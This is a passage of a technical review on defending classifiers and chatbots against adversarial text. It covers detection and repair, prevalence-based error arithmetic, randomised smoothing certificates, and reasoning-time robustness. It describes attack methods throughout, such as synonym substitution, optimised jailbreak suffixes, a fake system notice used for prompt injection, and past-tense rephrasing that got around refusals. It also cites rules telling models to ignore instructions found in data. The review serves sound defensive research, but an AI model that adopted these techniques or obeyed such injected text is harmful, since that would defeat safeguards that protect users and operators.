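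The complete system raised accuracy under TextFooler to 72.3% on SST-2 and from 12.4% to 89.2% on IMDb. It also helped against unseen attacks such as TextBugger, which alters characters, where accuracy on SST-2 rose from 30.6% to 67.7%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points on the review data sets and by 1.3 points on a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another.

False alarms do much less harm in this design than in RAPID. If the detector flags a clean text, random synonyms usually don't change its label. Applied to all of SST-2, they reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 91.8% with a classifier trained for them. RAPID keeps altering a flagged text until the label changes, so a false alarm on a correctly classified text produces an error whenever the search succeeds. The search method, PWWS, changed the labels of about 66% of the texts that RAPID's classifier had right on AG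 News, and about 93% on Yahoo.

Both systems let unflagged texts through unchanged, which gives an attacker a reason to target the detector. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test, in which attacks on an undefended classifier discarded any text that the detector would flag. BERT-Attack's success rate on SST-2 fell from 87.3% to 11.7%, but TextFooler's fell only from 60.9% to 35.9%. The attacks that still succeeded would never reach the repair step. Yang and Li tested RAPID against an attack that averages the classifier's scores over random variations, which lowered accuracy on AG News by three to seven points. That attack was not designed to evade the detector, so it is probably not the hardest test for RAPID.

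### Repair by language models

More recent systems use general-purpose language models for the same two jobs. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) uses a model to look for altered characters and words, correct them and explain each correction. In one example, the model changes "gurl" to "girl" and describes the spelling as a deliberate attempt to get past child-safety filters. That may be true, but many people write "gurl" for fun, and it's impossible to tell which from the text alone. An explanation like this could make the person checking a false alarm more likely to believe it.

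*Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) applies the idea to models that summarise code. In its example, an attacker renames a function from "float4" to "f256", and the summary wrongly describes an "F256 value". The repair gives the function and its variables descriptive names, and the summary then mentions a floating-point number again. The approach suits code because names can change without affecting what a program does.

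Repair is harder when the exact words matter. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on mathematics problems and reading questions with letters swapped in 10% of the words. The swaps were random typing errors, not attacks. Their detector found the damaged words with an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81, and a spelling repair restored the right word 67% to 70% of the time. But accuracy did not improve significantly in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and it got worse in one. Restoring the original text exactly brought accuracy back to normal, so the problem was the repairs.

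A topic classifier can work without most of a sentence's original words, but a mathematics problem may depend on one number that appears once. If a typing error turns 41 into 14, the result is still a valid number, so a detector or spelling checker has no basis for flagging it. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 73% to 13% when a model rewrote the damaged reading passages itself, because it altered facts needed to answer the questions.

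### Ten thousand sentences, one hundred attacks

The value of any of these repairs depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 10,000 news items arrive, and attackers have altered 1% of them in ways that fool the classifier. If the classifier labels the rest correctly, it makes 100 errors with no defence.

McDermott and colleagues found that Mask-Defense repairs 79.0% of TextFooler attacks on AG News and spoils 1.8% of clean texts. At those rates, if it rewrites every text in a stream of 100 attacks and about 9,900 clean texts, it corrects 79 labels and spoils about 178. That leaves about 199 errors, compared with 100 if no defence is used.

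More generally, let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $r$ the share of attacks repaired and $h$ the share of clean texts spoiled. Rewriting everything reduces errors only if $\pi r > (1-\pi)h$, or

$$\pi > \frac{h}{h+r} = \frac{0.018}{0.018+0.790} \approx 2.2\%$$

Now suppose RTD-Guard screens the texts first, with the true positive rate of 97.5% and false positive rate of 10% that Zhu and colleagues reported for the same attack and data set. Mask-Defense then rewrites only the flagged texts. It repairs $100 \times 0.975 \times 0.790 \approx 77$ attacks and spoils $9{,}900 \times 0.10 \times 0.018 \approx 18$ clean texts. With $t$ and $f$ for the two detection rates, the break-even prevalence becomes

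$$\pi > \frac{fh}{fh+tr} = \frac{0.0018}{0.0018+0.770} \approx 0.23\%$$

Screening gives up two repairs and avoids 160 new errors, even though the detector wrongly flags a tenth of all clean texts.

The same calculation for RAPID involves rather more guesswork. Yang and Li put its false positive rate at about 2%. If PWWS then changes the labels of 66% of the flagged clean texts, RAPID spoils about 131 of them. The last row of the table is for a system that combines RAPID's detector with Mask-Defense's gentler repairs, which nobody seems to have tested.

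| Defence | Attacks repaired | Clean texts spoiled | Errors left | Break-even prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | n/a |
| Mask-Defense on everything | 79 | 178 | 199 | 2.2% |
| RTD-Guard, then Mask-Defense | 77 | 18 | 41 | 0.23% |
| RAPID | 87 | 131 | 143 | 1.5% |
| RAPID's detector, then Mask-Defense | 71 | 4 | 32 | 0.05% |

RAPID repairs the most attacks but still leaves more errors than no defence. At this prevalence, doing little harm to clean text matters more than nearly always succeeding on attacked text. RAPID would also spend most of its repair time on clean texts. It would flag about 198 of them, and running PWWS on a clean news item took 2.1 seconds, so repairing them would take nearly seven minutes, compared with about two minutes for the 90 detected attacks.

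These calculations treat every error as equally bad. If spoiling a clean text is ten times as bad as leaving an attack uncorrected, the break-even point for RTD-Guard with Mask-Defense rises from 0.23% to about 2.3%. That weighting may be realistic for a mail service, where losing a genuine message is worse than delivering a junk one.

They also assume that flagged texts are no easier to repair or spoil than others. This hardly matters for attacked texts, because RTD-Guard misses so few that the number repaired must be between 76.5 and 79. It could matter a great deal for clean texts, though. RTD-Guard flags texts whose odd words affect the label, and Mask-Defense replaces odd words, so the clean texts that RTD-Guard flags may well be the ones that Mask-Defense spoils. In the worst case, all 178 vulnerable texts would be among the 990 flagged by mistake, and screening would prevent no errors.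 The true number spoiled is probably well above 18, but only a test of the two systems together could establish it.

### Most flagged texts are clean

In the same stream, RTD-Guard flags 97.5 attacked texts on average and 990 clean ones. Only about 9% of the flagged texts are attacks. The general formula is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

A detector with a true positive rate of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 100 attacks and 10 clean texts, so about 91% of its flags would be correct. These rates come from the work on jailbreaks described in the section on Test-Time Immunization and JailbreaksOverTime. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the lower false positive rate. If RTD-Guard's true positive rate rose to 99.7% but it still flagged 10% of clean texts, the share of correct flags would stay at 9%.

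| Prevalence | Correct flags at 97.5% true and 10% false positives | Correct flags at 99.7% true and 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 52% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 50% |

When one text in a thousand is an attack, about half of even the better detector's flags are wrong. An operator who doesn't know how common attacks are therefore can't tell from a flag alone how likely the text is to be an attack, but could estimate this roughly by checking a random sample of flagged texts by hand.

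### Rejecting, repairing or asking a person

An operator who rejects every text that RTD-Guard flags stops nearly all the attacks but loses a tenth of the clean texts. No mail service could accept that loss, but it might be acceptable to a company that only wants to know its customers' average opinion, the case for which Yoo and colleagues recommend discarding attacked reviews. Even then, the average could shift, because the discarded clean reviews would probably include more slang and more writing by people using a second language. With the better detector, the operator would lose only ten clean texts in 9,900, which makes rejection reasonable for many purposes.

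Repair suits a detector with many false alarms, as long as the repair seldom changes a correct label. Mask-Defense meets this condition, but RAPID doesn't. RAPID's repair is closer to rejecting the classifier's label, and it makes sense only when most flagged texts are attacks.

Having a person label the flagged texts should give the most accurate labels, since by definition these attacks do not mislead human readers. But reading 1,088 flagged texts at a minute each would take about 18 hours, and a reader who finds an attack in only one of every eleven texts may stop looking carefully. The better detector would flag only 110 texts, which would take under two hours to read.

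The operator can also combine repair with referral by having Mask-Defense rewrite the flagged texts and a person read only those whose labels change. Under the assumptions above, these would be the 77 repaired attacks and the 18 spoiled clean texts, plus any attacks that moved from one wrong label to another. About four in five would be attacks. Checking them all would take about an hour and a half, and the reader could correct the 18 spoiled labels, leaving at most 23 errors in the stream. If detection and repair were closely linked, the reader might have to check up to about 255 texts, but would still see every spoiled label before it went out.

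### What balanced test sets leave out

Published tests seldom use a stream like this one. Wang and colleagues tested their detector on sets of 500 clean and 500 attacked texts. For TextFooler attacks on SST-2, 91.1% of the detector's flags were correct, which implies it flagged nearly 9% of clean texts. If only 1% of the texts were attacked, about 9% of its flags would be correct.

The dataset that Yoo and colleagues released, which was also used to test RTD-Guard, has roughly equal numbers of clean and attacked texts in its main version. In a second version, the proportions depend on how often each attack succeeds. For TF-adj on IMDb, the second version has about one attacked text to nine clean ones. Yoo and colleagues' own detector, RDE, caught 98.8% of these attacks in both versions, but its F1 score fell from 95.0% in the first to 73.7% in the second. With the same true and false positive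 rates, its F1 score would be about 17% if 1% of texts were attacked. F1 scores from balanced test sets are therefore a poor guide to performance in use, while true and false positive rates apply at any prevalence, as long as the texts are similar.

Both arrangements also leave out failed attacks. A real attacker who cannot query the classifier will send many texts that don't change its label. When Yoo and colleagues included failed attacks, detection became much worse for BAE and TF-adj, which fail most often. Some failed attacks are almost identical to clean texts, so missing them does little harm to a classifier's accuracy.

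RAPID can do harm when it flags failed attacks. Its detector learned to treat them as attacks, but their labels are still correct, and RAPID's repair would push them to wrong ones. On AG News, about 79 of every 100 BAE attempts fail. If RAPID flagged failed attempts as often as successful ones, and PWWS changed their labels at its usual rate, RAPID would repair about 11 of the 21 successful attacks and cause errors on about 30 of the 79 failed ones. Texts that resisted BAE may also resist PWWS, so the real damage could be smaller. Yang and Li's test set did not include this case, because it used the clean original wherever an attack had failed.

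## DiffTextPure: random rewriting, guarantees and attackers who know the defence

Mask-Defense rewrites a given text the same way every time, so an attacker with a copy of it can check in advance which alterations survive. Random rewriting makes that harder. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffTextPure (for "diffuse text and purify"), a rewriter that corrupts part of each incoming text at random and has a language model restore it. Randomness also makes it possible to prove that no attack can change a system's answer by altering fewer than a certain number of words, although that number is small.

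### Corrupting and restoring

DiffTextPure handles each text in three steps:

1. Corrupt each token with probability $\beta$. One version of the method replaces the chosen tokens with blanks, and the other replaces them with random tokens from the vocabulary.
2. Give the corrupted text to a denoiser, a model that tries to recover the original.
3. Pass the restored text to the chatbot, classifier or detector.

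Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 in their attack tests. Their usual denoiser was a diffusion language model, which learns to write by gradually undoing this kind of corruption. The system needs no examples of attacks and no access to the chatbot's internal states.

Let $z$ be the corrupted text and $x_0$ a possible original. By Bayes' rule, an ideal denoiser would choose $x_0$ with probability

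$$p(x_0 \mid z) \propto p_\theta(x_0)\, p(z \mid x_0)$$

The first factor is the probability that the language model assigns to $x_0$. The second is the probability that the corruption would turn $x_0$ into $z$, which is higher when the two differ less.

In the random-replacement version, with the paper's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each token stays the same with probability 0.75 and becomes any particular other token with probability $0.25/50{,}256$, or about five in a million. The first probability is about 150,000 times the second, so the denoiser should change a token only if the new one makes the whole text more than 150,000 times as probable. Suppose an attacker changes "cold" to "chilly" in "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude", and the corruption then turns "waiter" into "carburettor". Almost any word for restaurant staff is enough of an improvement on "carburettor" to meet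 that condition. But "cold" is nowhere near 150,000 times as probable as "chilly", so the denoiser will probably leave "chilly" in place unless the corruption replaced it too.

Odd strings are much harder to restore. Some jailbreaks end in a run of brackets, code fragments and unrelated words that a search program has found. If the run is 20 tokens long, the chance that the corruption misses all of them is $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. The context doesn't indicate what the missing tokens were, so the denoiser fills in something else and the string usually stops working. The request is in ordinary English, so the denoiser tends to restore its missing words. In one of the paper's examples, the denoiser returned a request for a death threat intact but altered the string after it, and the chatbot refused.

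In another example, the denoiser changed "hack into a corporate network" to "log into a corporate network", and the chatbot answered the harmless question. Chen and colleagues count this as a successful defence. But a denoiser that tends to substitute common phrases may also change the meaning of an unusual clean input.

The choice of denoiser matters a great deal. When Chen and colleagues tried chatbots as denoisers, Vicuna often repeated its instructions and Llama-3 sometimes returned nothing useful. GPT-4o filled blanks well, but with random replacements it had no marker showing which words to repair, and it often changed harmful words into harmless ones before the text reached the detector.

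### How many changed words a majority can survive

The guarantee comes from randomised smoothing, which researchers had already used to protect image classifiers. The defender classifies many randomly corrupted versions of a text and returns the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the share of corrupted versions of the clean text that get the correct label, and suppose an attacker changes $d$ words.

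Imagine that the corruption hides each word with probability $\beta$, and that it hides the same positions in the clean text and the attacked one. With probability $\beta^d$ it hides all the altered words. What remains of the two texts is then identical, so the denoiser and the classifier have no way to treat them differently. In the other versions at least one altered word is visible, and in the worst case all of these versions turn against the correct label. They make up $1 - \beta^d$ of the total, so the correct label's new share, $p_{\text{adv}}$, satisfies

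$$p_{\text{adv}} \geq p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$$

The correct label keeps its majority if the right-hand side is above one half. Suppose the corruption hides 90% of the words and the classifier still classifies 95% of the versions correctly.

| Changed words | Versions in which an altered word is visible | Smallest possible share for the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 76.0% |
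| 3 | 27.1% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 60.6% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 54.0% |
| 6 | 46.9% | 48.1% |

The majority is safe against any five changed words, but only if the classifier is right 95% of the time with nine-tenths of the text missing. That may be possible when classifying the topic of a 50-word news item, which would have about five words left, but the restaurant review would have only one. Hiding fewer words soon removes the guarantee. If $\beta$ is 0.5 or less, a single changed word is visible in at least half of the versions, so this argument gives no guarantee even if the classifier makes no mistakes on clean text.

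The defender also has to estimate $p_A$ from a limited number of versions. If eleven versions all get the same label, the defender can be 95% confident only that $p_A$ is at least 76%, which in this example would cover two changed words instead of five. Showing with the same confidence that $p_A$ is at least 95% takes 59 versions that all agree. Each version needs one pass to refill it and one to classify it, so a text takes 118 passes, or about 0.4 seconds at the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for BERT.

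### The published bounds

Chen and colleagues applied smoothing to a detector that labels prompts safe or unsafe. They tested four chatbots as detectors on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. A harmful request may depend on only two or three words, so hiding most of the text would make the request unrecognisable. They therefore set $\beta$ to 0.1, which rules out a guarantee by majority vote. Instead, the detector flags a prompt if at least 0.0046% of its versions (about one in 22,000) look unsafe.

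This threshold makes the bound useful again. If the detector flags 99.9% of the versions of a harmful request, it will still flag at least $0.999 - (1 - 0.1^2) = 0.9\%$ after an attacker changes two tokens, which is far above the threshold. After three changes, it could flag none. The next table gives the average number of changed tokens that each detector provably survives.

| Detector | Corruption by blanks | Corruption by random replacement |
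|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Chen and colleagues also certified SmoothLLM, which they implemented as random changes to characters. With GPT-4o, it survived an average of 3.84 changed characters.

All these numbers depend on the threshold. When Chen and colleagues recalculated six of the token results with a threshold of 10% or 50%, the average fell to zero. They had chosen the original threshold, 0.0046%, by running the detector on 100,000 versions of each prompt in a harmless set. If none of the 100,000 looks unsafe, the true rate for that prompt is below 0.0046% with 99% confidence. Because they used these prompts to choose the threshold, the prompts can't provide an independent estimate of the false positive rate. Other harmless prompts, such as a crime novelist's questions, might well look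 unsafe in one version out of 22,000, which is about the threshold.

The low threshold also works only because "unsafe" is the only answer the detector has to protect. A review classifier has to protect both "favourable" and "unfavourable", and many reviews would exceed such a low threshold for both labels.

A second bound concerns text added to the end of a prompt. For Llama-3-8B with random replacement, it is 6.41 tokens. The revised paper explains that this is the number of substituted tokens within a region that includes padding the defender has added. An earlier version described it as the length of a suffix, but the bound does not mean that the detector can withstand any six-token suffix.

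Chen and colleagues used a million versions of each harmful prompt to calculate the bounds, and the full set of tests took about two weeks on eight H800 data-centre graphics cards. A service that applied the same rule would need about 100,000 versions of each harmless prompt to show that the prompt was below the threshold, and most prompts are harmless. DiffTextPure restores a single random version of each input, which takes far less computation, but the guarantee doesn't cover that use.

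### What the guarantee covers

The bound depends only on how many positions differ between the two texts, not on how the attacker chose the words, how many queries the search took or whether the attacker had the model's parameters. A guarantee against two changed tokens therefore holds against any attack that changes no more than two, including attacks not yet invented, whereas testing a defence shows only how it handles the attacks tested.

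The guarantee does not hold at all beyond that number. It also excludes insertions and deletions, which shift every later token to a new position. It probably excludes many misspellings too, because they split into more tokens than the original word. Rephrasing a sentence changes the token at nearly every position. Of the three attack types, only word substitution fits the guarantee, and TextFooler typically changed three or four words in a twenty-word review.

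The guarantee also covers some edits that should change the answer. Replacing one word turns "the waiter was rude" into "the waiter was charming", and a classifier that labels the first sentence a complaint with a one-word guarantee must label the second a complaint too. Chen and colleagues estimated a reasonable level of robustness by marking the fewest tokens in each harmful request whose removal would make it harmless. By this estimate, a detector should keep its answer for at most 2.12 changed tokens on average. GPT-4o's 2.02 is close to that limit, so little is left to gain on short requests.

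Long requests leave more room for improvement. Repeating each request five times raised the estimated limit to 14.60 tokens, but the bound for Llama-3-8B reached only 6.62. In one test on the short requests, with GPT-4o as the denoiser, the bound was 2.76, which is above the estimated limit. GPT-4o could apparently reconstruct a harmful-looking request from the context after the important words were gone.

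### MaskPure, and testing on stored or fresh attacks

A year earlier, *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) used a similar method to protect text classifiers. It makes 11 copies of a text, hides a random 30% of the words in each, has BERT refill them, classifies the copies and combines the results. BERT trains on ordinary texts from the same data set and needs no attack examples. If it fills all the gaps in a copy at once, MaskPure takes 22 passes for a text of any length, compared with about 54 for Mask-Defense on a news item.

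Mask-Defense and MaskPure also differ in how their designers tested them. McDermott and colleagues used stored attacks, prepared once against the undefended classifier. Gietz and Kalita ran a fresh attack on each defended system, so the attack could adapt to the defence. The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two defences, as it did in Wang and colleagues' comparison of back-translation with random synonyms.

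Gietz and Kalita tried three ways of combining the 11 results. The first averages the classifier's scores. The second counts votes and reports each label's share, such as 80% and 20%. The third also counts votes but reports 100% for the winning label and 0% for the rest. Their accuracies on AG News follow.

| Method | Clean | Under TextFooler | Under DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.9% | 16.5% | 37.1% |
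| MaskPure, average scores | 95.6% | 53.5% | 68.9% |
| MaskPure, vote shares | 95.6% | 69.3% | 79.2% |
| MaskPure, winner only | 95.6% | 84.0% | 87.8% |

(The clean accuracies come from the TextFooler runs.)

The last two methods count the same votes, so they give a text the same label except when there are ties. Reporting only the winning label raises accuracy under TextFooler by nearly 15 points, even though it doesn't repair any additional text. This is probably because TextFooler uses changes in the scores to guide its search, and this method hides those changes until the winner flips. Gietz and Kalita similarly conclude that attacks need to improve to keep up with voting defences. An attacker could probably recover some of the hidden information by sending the same text several times and counting how often each label came back.

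Even an attack run afresh against the defence may be badly suited to it. TextFooler was designed for a classifier that returns steady, detailed scores, so running it unchanged against a random voting system doesn't test what an attacker who understood the system could do. MaskPure's 84.0% is much better evidence than a result on stored attacks would be, but it is an estimate for one search method that was not adapted to the defence.

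MaskPure also comes with a certificate, but the published numbers of tolerated word changes appear to be too high by one. When the system hides 30% of the words, a single altered word is visible in 70% of the copies, so no majority is provably safe. Yet Gietz and Kalita report that a typical text is safe against one changed word at this setting. All six values in their table make sense if they reported the smallest number of changes that breaks the guarantee instead of the largest number for which it holds. Hiding 60% of the words would then protect a typical text against one change instead of the reported two.

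### Attacks on the complete system

Chen and colleagues made the same comparison for chatbots, with a much stronger attacker. They first prepared jailbreaks against undefended chatbots and tested them on defended chatbots. Then they gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and the defence, and had it attack the complete system. These are the shares of 50 harmful requests that Llama-3-8B refused.

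| Defence | Attack prepared without the defence | Attack on the complete system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Filter for improbable text | 100% | 0% |
| Example refusals in the prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 98% | 0% |
| Safety prompt tuned against attacks | 100% | 0% |
| DiffTextPure, random replacement | 100% | 82% |
| DiffTextPure, blanks | 100% | 80% |

The first four defences are deterministic, so they respond to the same input in the same way every time. Across three chatbots, none of them kept refusals above 2% when the attacker knew the defence, although they had looked nearly perfect against the same attack prepared without them. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to the defences they tested.

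DiffTextPure's results probably overstate its strength. The attack was designed for deterministic systems, and randomness disrupted its search so much that it often failed to converge in the steps allowed. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the figures of 80% or more as an upper limit that a better attack could lower. The proven bounds don't show how well DiffTextPure would resist such an attack, because they apply to a different system and to only a few changed tokens, whereas these attacks added 20 tokens.

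DiffTextPure seemed to make one attack more effective. Against a long, natural-looking jailbreak, Vicuna refused 66% of requests without a defence, but only 16% with random replacement and 30% with blanks. Natural text gives a denoiser little to remove. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the denoiser had made the request harmless.

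Research on images gives reason to expect better attacks. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Francesco Croce and colleagues examined image defences that adapt to each input. They found that none improved significantly on a fixed model under careful attack, and that some weakened the model they were meant to protect. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey from June 2026, describes a later attack that worked through the whole process of adding and removing noise. It lowered the measured accuracy of defended image classifiers by about 20 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

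The survey found no published diffusion-based adaptive attack of this kind that had broken any of the three text-classifier defences it reviewed. These include MaskPure and DiffuseDef, which denoises a classifier's internal vectors and combines several results. The survey describes the lack of attacks as a gap in the research rather than evidence for the defences, because researchers have not yet tested them in the way that exposed weaknesses in the image defences.

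Defenders can argue that few real attackers have this much knowledge or time. Against Llama-3-8B with the filter for improbable text, even a shortened version of Chen and colleagues' attack needed full access to the model, about 51,200 trials and 11 minutes of computing per prompt. A spammer may learn only whether a message arrived. Results on attacks prepared without the defence are more realistic for such an attacker, and Chen and colleagues agree that a defence with almost no worst-case robustness can still have practical value. Defences also differ in this easier setting. Against suffixes from another attack on Vicuna, the refusal rate was only 24% with the filter for improbable text, but 92% with DiffTextPure using random replacement.

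This reply is fairly convincing for a service that limits queries, returns only labels and keeps its model private. It is much weaker if the defence consists of public models such as BERT, which an attacker can query privately without limit. The demanding search also has to succeed only once, because whoever finds a working jailbreak can pass it on to people who know nothing about the defence.

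## Reasoning models: spending more computation on each input

A general language model can classify text without any training for the task if the operator lists the labels in a prompt and adds the text. Such a model is trained on far more text than BERT, so it might correctly interpret a misspelling or an odd synonym without help. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can also use more computation on a puzzling text than on an easy one. If these abilities were enough to resist attacks, the defender would need no attack examples and no separate detector.

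### How often altered text misleads large models

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by replacing words with synonyms. Their attacker sees only the model's label, so it uses a small substitute model to search for replacements. To train the substitute, the attacker collects the target's labels for 50 texts and sorts the texts into three broad groups.

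The table gives attack success rates from September 2025. Emotion contains Twitter messages with six possible labels, and SST-5 contains movie reviews graded from very negative to very positive. With five attempts, the attack succeeds if any of five altered versions changes the label. In the last column, GPT-4o paraphrases the altered text before it reaches the target.

| Data set and target | One attempt | Five attempts | One attempt, after paraphrasing |
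|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, GPT-4o | 40.8% | 63.7% | 21.4% |
| Emotion, GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 75.2% | 36.0% |
| SST-5, GPT-4o | 32.0% | 56.1% | 26.5% |
| SST-5, GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 80.7% | 44.3% |

These rates probably overstate the danger. Any change of label counts as a success, so moving a review from "very positive" to "positive" counts as much as reversing it. Many Twitter messages also express more than one emotion, so even a harmless rewording would change some of their labels. Still, GPT-4.1 was easier to fool than GPT-4o in every comparison, so newer models are not automatically safer. Adding a warning about possible attacks to the prompt lowered the rates by only three to seven points.

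The figures for 2026 models come from tests of other kinds of alteration. In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported GPT-5.4's accuracy with random typing errors in a tenth of the words, averaged over four sets of reading, common-sense and mathematics questions. The section on RAPID also discusses their study of spelling repairs.

| GPT-5.4 setting | Clean | Wrong neighbouring key | Adjacent letters swapped |
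|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| High reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

Reasoning did not help here, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that it made the damage worse, perhaps by carrying an early misreading through more steps. The evidence for harm is weaker, because each figure comes from 100 questions per task and differences of a few points could be chance. In one task, accuracy without reasoning rose by three points after the letters were swapped. Reasoning also cannot restore a number whose digits have been swapped. In tests on four smaller models, swaps in numbers turned right answers into wrong ones 77% of the time, compared with 33% for other swaps.

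Inserted instructions are a more serious problem for 2026 models. In November 2026, *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) reported tests of OpenAI's gpt-6-luna as a text classifier. A plain note added to the text controlled the label in 114 of 189 articles. The defence used the model's confidence scores to hold back suspicious answers, with a threshold set to stop about 5% of clean inputs. It missed 76 of the 114 hijacks. An inserted note adds to a text instead of disguising it, so this result is little evidence about synonym attacks, but it shows that capability alone does not make a 2026 model safe.

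### Adapting to one input without changing the model

A reasoning model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the input and on everything the model has written so far. If it writes, "This paragraph tells me to answer 42, but the user asked for a sum," that sentence becomes part of the text from which it computes its answer. The computation has adapted to this input, although the model's parameters haven't changed. The reasoning, good or bad, is discarded after the answer, so it doesn't help the model handle the next copy of the same attack.

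In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They requested different levels of reasoning effort from two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and measured the computation the models actually used. They did not train the models against the attacks in the study or describe the attacks to them.

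In the simplest task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore all text between two tags. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model give a specific wrong answer, such as 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. Some attacks filled the space with dozens of worked examples that ended in the wrong answer. In others, an attacking language model had up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. It came up with a fake system notice saying that all answers were set to 42 until an error was resolved.

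| Task | Attacker's aim | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with text to ignore | A chosen wrong answer | Success fell towards zero |
| Questions about a web page with inserted instructions | The output "COMPROMISED" | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Following clear-cut rules | A broken rule | Success fell |
| Refusing harmful requests that the attacker may rephrase | Forbidden information | Little change |
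| Labelling altered photographs | A wrong label | Success fell, but stayed high |

These tests are better than many in the literature on rewriting because the attacking model could query the system it was attacking. Zaremba and colleagues also gave an attacker full access to the model's parameters and let it insert arbitrary vectors in place of words. More reasoning also reduced the success of this attack on nearly every task, though the attack almost always succeeded with enough unrestricted vectors.

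Forty people then tried to make o1-preview break its content rules without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels in between were all close to 16, so the benefit did not grow steadily. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

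In the arithmetic task, the prompt marked the untrusted text and instructed the model to ignore it, so more reasoning gave the model more chances to apply that instruction. A review classifier can't ignore an altered review, because that is the text it has to classify, and no tag separates the attacker's words from the customer's. Zaremba and colleagues did not test synonym attacks on text classification, so their results support using reasoning against inserted instructions much more strongly than against altered words.

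### Ambiguous rules are a different problem

More reasoning can help a model classify a review in which an attacker has changed "rude" to "discourteous", because the review still has a correct label that a careful reader can find. But a rule such as "do not assist with illicit behaviour" may have no agreed answer for a borderline request.

In one example from Zaremba and colleagues, the model refuses a request for ways to plagiarise academic work without getting caught. When the request is reworded in the past tense, as a question about how people did this in previous years, the model gives a general account of copying and poor citation. The automatic grader counted that answer as a violation, but Zaremba and colleagues reviewed it and found nothing illegal in it. Extra reasoning can't resolve a mismatch between the rule the grader applies and the rule the model applies.

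The rephrased requests also stretch the definition of a perturbed input, because the attacking model often began by removing any sign of bad intent, which may make the request a different one. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its rules to the law. More time may help a judge apply a clear law, but someone else has to fix a vague one. This explanation is reasonable, but a developer could use it to blame almost any successful jailbreak on an unclear policy, so the results with clear rules are the ones to rely on.

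### When longer reasoning fails to help

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (July 2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12 open models. They cut off the reasoning at a fixed number of tokens, or added the word "Wait," if a model was about to finish early. When they raised the limit from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of inserted instructions that QwQ-32B correctly ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, as in OpenAI's results. They too prompted the models not to follow instructions found in the data.

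Wu and colleagues also found a cost that OpenAI's study did not consider, because OpenAI hides its models' reasoning from users. If $p$ is the smallest chance that any given token reveals something harmful or secret, the chance of at least one such token in $L$ tokens of visible reasoning is

$$P \geq 1 - (1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In their tests, one model's reasoning stayed free of the inserted instruction in about 90% of cases at first, but in fewer than 20% as the limit rose. This matters most when the prompt contains a password or the request is for dangerous information. A review classifier has no such secret, but an attacker who can read why it treated a text as suspicious can improve the next attempt.

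*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, October 2025) replies to the results on altered photographs. It points out that the attack's success rate against OpenAI's model fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. McDonald, Lei and colleagues propose that reasoning helps only if the model can already make sense of the attacked input, which depends on whether its training data contained similar material. They compared three image-reading models, one with no adversarial training, one with some and one with a great deal. An instruction to disregard misleading text in the picture made the attack clearly harder only against the model with the most adversarial training.

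Their experiments used images, but one of Zhu and colleagues' results on text fits the same explanation. Swapped letters break a word into fragments that a model has rarely seen, and the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 95% to 79% on mathematics problems with swapped letters. Errors typical of scanned documents broke up even more words, but into familiar fragments, and accuracy stayed above 90%. If McDonald and colleagues are right, reasoning adds to the protection from training but cannot replace it. OpenAI has continued to train against attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that another model had found, and reports attack success rates below 4% in one series of tests in July 2026.

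Reasoning may also do little to help a model used only to detect attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared several Gemini, Claude and GPT models with and without reasoning in March 2026, and each had a higher F1 score without it. The test limited reasoning to 1,024 tokens or the "low" setting, so longer reasoning might have done better.

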